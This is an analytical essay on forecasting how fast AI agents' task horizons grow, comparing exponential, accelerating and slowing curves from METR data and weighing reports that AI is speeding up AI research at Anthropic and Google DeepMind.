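*AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's April 2025 scenario, had a much steeper curve, with each doubling faster than the last. It put the 80% horizon at roughly four hours by the end of 2025. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released that November, had an 80% horizon of 32 minutes, about three doublings short. Naam calculates that the scenario's curve was 111 times as high as OpenAI's internal 80% horizon, which would put the curve at about 22 hours. Strong models' 80% horizons have usually been between a tenth and a quarter of their 50% horizons, so a model with a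 50% horizon of 40 hours would have an 80% horizon of 4 to 10 hours, still below the curve but by a smaller factor than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was.

Mowshowitz (2026), however, judges in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that AI is speeding up AI research several months earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI.) If both comparisons are right, agents began to speed up research at shorter horizons than the scenario assumed. A forecast could therefore be wrong about horizons but roughly right about when AI speeds up research, or the other way round.

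### Which curve to extend

These forecasts disagree mostly about the shape of the curve. The simplest choice is a single exponential through all the data since 2019. METR compared it with a straight line in hours and with a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date, and the exponential fitted far better. METR rejected an S-shaped curve because growth had shown no sign of slowing, and because the left half of an S looks just like an exponential, so tiny changes in the data shift the estimated ceiling a lot. That sensitivity is a sound reason not to estimate a ceiling, but it doesn't show whether one exists. The comparison also stops in March 2025, before most of the recent fast growth.

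Many people now extrapolate from a faster trend line that starts in 2023 or 2024. Epoch AI supports this choice with its finding that progress accelerated on three measures of capability, but all three concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer and reinforcement learning works well. Epoch AI found no similar acceleration on WeirdML, where models had no external tools, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change reliably. The faster trend may therefore hold for tasks like METR's but not for much other work.

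In August 2025, Greenblatt thought the speed-up might have been a one-time gain around the release of o3, followed by growth near the old rate. Later measurements make that unlikely. On TH1.1, horizons rose from about two hours for o3 in April 2025 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. That is 2.6 doublings in the ten months after the supposed one-time gain, or one about every four months.

#### Faster than exponential

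One argument that the curve will keep getting steeper is based on the skills people need for projects of different lengths. Greenblatt suggests that a project of a few years takes much the same skills as one of a few months, whereas the skills for a day's or a week's work aren't enough for several months. If so, an agent that could handle projects lasting months would need little more to handle ones lasting years. Cotra's argument that long projects can be divided into shorter ones supports the same conclusion.

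To see the effect, suppose that the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each one after it takes 10% less time than the last. Going from 40 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours would take 16 months instead of the 20 months a steady pace would need. The difference is modest at first, but the shrinking doubling times add up to only 36 months:

3.6 + 3.24 + 2.92 + … = 3.6 / (1 − 0.9) = 36 months

By then the horizon would be infinite, which means only that length would no longer be what makes the agent fail.

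METR's data don't show this yet. Greenblatt considered the plain exponential a good fit over many doublings, and gave a 10–15% chance that a faster-than-exponential curve would double the average growth rate before agents reached an 80% horizon of one month. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led *AI 2027*, put the chance at about 35%. The argument is mostly about tasks longer than METR has been able to measure well, so the good fit on shorter tasks is weak evidence against it. If the horizon did suddenly shoot up, the cause might only be another range of task lengths over which difficulty for AI hardly rises, like the one Nguyen and Fithian found.

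#### A slowdown

Others expect horizon growth to slow because developers can't keep increasing training compute at the present rate. Training compute has grown three- to fourfold a year, about as fast as horizons did on the long-run trend. If compute growth caused horizon growth and the two were proportional, halving the growth rate of compute would lengthen a seven-month horizon doubling time to 14 months. Greenblatt expected compute growth to start slowing around 2029.

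Since 2024, however, horizons have grown much faster than training computation, so something else must have contributed. A likely candidate is reinforcement learning, which began as such a small part of the training budget that developers could increase it many times over without spending much more in total. Such increases can't continue once it takes up a large share of the budget, and some forecasters expected it to reach that point in 2026 or 2027. A doubling time of 3.6 months in November 2026 shows no sign of a slowdown, though one that began in the autumn would hardly be visible yet.

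Money is the other possible limit, and revenue is a rough guide to how much developers can afford. Todd (2026) reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. The total could accelerate even if neither OpenAI nor Anthropic did, because OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, and Anthropic became a larger part of the total. Such growth postpones a shortage of money, but it can't go on for long, since two more years at the eightfold rate would multiply revenue by 64.

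None of these curves is clearly right. For forecasts of less than a year, the rate since 2024 has the best record. Greenblatt expected a partial return to the old rate, which put his forecast off by about four months. For forecasts of several years, the choice of curve matters more than anything METR can measure, and there is little evidence for any of the curves.

### 200 hours in July 2027

Kinniment and colleagues extend their trend to a 50% horizon of 200 hours in July 2027. They call this projection naive, a forecasting term for one that carries the past rate forward without modelling its causes. It does not account for AI speeding up research or for a shortage of computing power, so the horizon could reach 200 hours earlier or later than projected.

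If the horizon is 40 hours in November 2026 and doubles every 3.6 months, it reaches about 190 hours eight months later. The table shows the results using the ends of METR's interval for the doubling time, and using a starting horizon half or twice as long.

| Horizon in November 2026 | Doubling every 2.1 months | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 4.9 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 hours | 280 hours | 93 hours | 62 hours |
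| 40 hours | 560 hours | 190 hours | 120 hours |
| 80 hours | 1,120 hours | 370 hours | 250 hours |

The results range from a week and a half of work to almost seven months. The extremes are unlikely, because both numbers would have to be wrong in the same direction. But even if the starting point is exactly 40 hours, the July figure could be anywhere from 120 to 560 hours without any change in the trend.

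It may also be hard to check whether the projection came true. METR would need tasks well above 200 hours that the best agents fail. At the $59 an hour it paid in its first study, one successful human attempt at a 200-hour task would cost almost $12,000. If METR used estimated times instead of timing people, a systematic error of a factor of two would move the date on which agents reach 200 hours by 3.6 months.

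Two hundred hours is five working weeks, and a horizon that long may be less meaningful. Cotra doubts that the concept holds up at several weeks of work, and Greenblatt expected horizons to lose their clear meaning once the 80% horizon passed a month. By the usual ratios, a model with a 50% horizon of 200 hours would have an 80% horizon of 20 to 50 hours, so METR's projection is past the point where Cotra has doubts but hasn't reached Greenblatt's threshold.

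### Steady or accelerating?

A horizon that keeps doubling can look like steady progress on a logarithmic axis and like an explosion on a linear one. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes on TH1.1, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, reached about 12 hours. That increase was larger in hours than all the progress up to Opus 4.5, but on a logarithmic axis it was 1.2 doublings, about the same as going from 5 minutes to 11.

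Hours are a natural unit for an employer who wants to know how large a job an agent can take over, but the logarithm of the horizon is closer to what testers usually mean by ability. When Nguyen and Fithian estimated ability from the pattern of passes and fails, their estimates matched the logarithm of METR's horizons almost perfectly. But their scale gets its units from the logistic formula, and a formula of a different shape would stretch some parts of the scale and compress others, so progress looks steady partly because of the formula they chose.

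The same problem affects claims that progress sped up in 2024. If each new record is a single number on one scale, anyone can remove an apparent acceleration by rescaling the range where it occurs. There is some reason to do this a little, because the best horizons rose from about 9 to 39 minutes in 2024, mostly within the range where Nguyen and Fithian found that longer tasks were hardly more difficult. But rescaling that range can't explain all of the acceleration, since growth stayed fast well above it.

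Some comparisons don't depend on the scale. If one company's models took twelve months to get from one level to another and a second company's took six months to get between the same two levels, the second was faster over that stretch. Disputes about the pace of AI progress would be easier to settle if more of them were about comparisons like this.

### The pace at Anthropic and Google

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked for a change of pace without using task horizons. A small METR team spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees, and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as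 fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the team would not have been surprised by a true figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

The published evidence is mainly AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Alternative analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

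The apparent trend depends heavily on whether unreleased models are included. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's public models alone could be read as showing a single jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate. With the internal models added, a jump alone no longer fits. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before matched the points quite well. That pattern could reflect one very good training run and a moderate speed-up, which would put the company in a different position from one whose research has doubled in speed.

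nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that has continued since 2024, accepts the acceleration but doubts the usual explanation for it. The ECI trend for the best models also became about twice as steep in 2024, when reasoning models appeared. That change came from OpenAI's models, and Anthropic's showed nothing similar until late 2025. Each company therefore sped up once, by about the same factor, and nobody credited coding agents with the first speed-up because agents weren't good enough then. Anthropic may simply have got the gains from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI did.

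METR thinks AI itself is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, though it calls this judgment very uncertain and thinks other factors probably mattered in late 2025. If progress is 1.9 times as fast overall, an 80% share would mean that AI alone makes it about 1.7 times as fast. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the change. Outsiders can't check the rest of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers.

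The result surprised people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its safety policy. The threshold is progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause. Cotra did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version.

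Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. The simplest way to get such a result (not necessarily her model) is to suppose that the pace doubled over the past year and that each further doubling takes half as long as the last. The next doublings would take six months, three months, six weeks and so on, so all of them would happen within twelve months. This only works if nothing else, such as the time experiments take to run, starts to slow research down. METR found no clear bottleneck, but its analysis of possible bottlenecks is redacted.

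Task horizons neither confirm nor rule out a 1.9-fold speedup. If horizons had been doubling every four months before October 2025, such a speedup would mean doubling about every two months. METR's November estimate of the doubling time is 3.6 months, but its interval extends down to 2.1 months, and Anthropic's models could be improving faster than the trend for all developers.

Google DeepMind's October report on Gemini 4 Argon, by contrast, found no significant speed-up in the company's own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt, the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and the company credited Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and organizational investment. But in an interview published in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major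 factor in the recent gains, The News International reported.

The two companies' results don't contradict each other, since they come from different indexes and Google may use its agents less effectively. Google DeepMind assessed itself, while METR was an outside evaluator that could publish only part of what it saw. Results from the next year should help us decide between the explanations. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's progress should continue at its new rate without speeding up again. If AI is causing most of the acceleration, the rate should keep rising as the models improve, and Google's index should start rising faster too.
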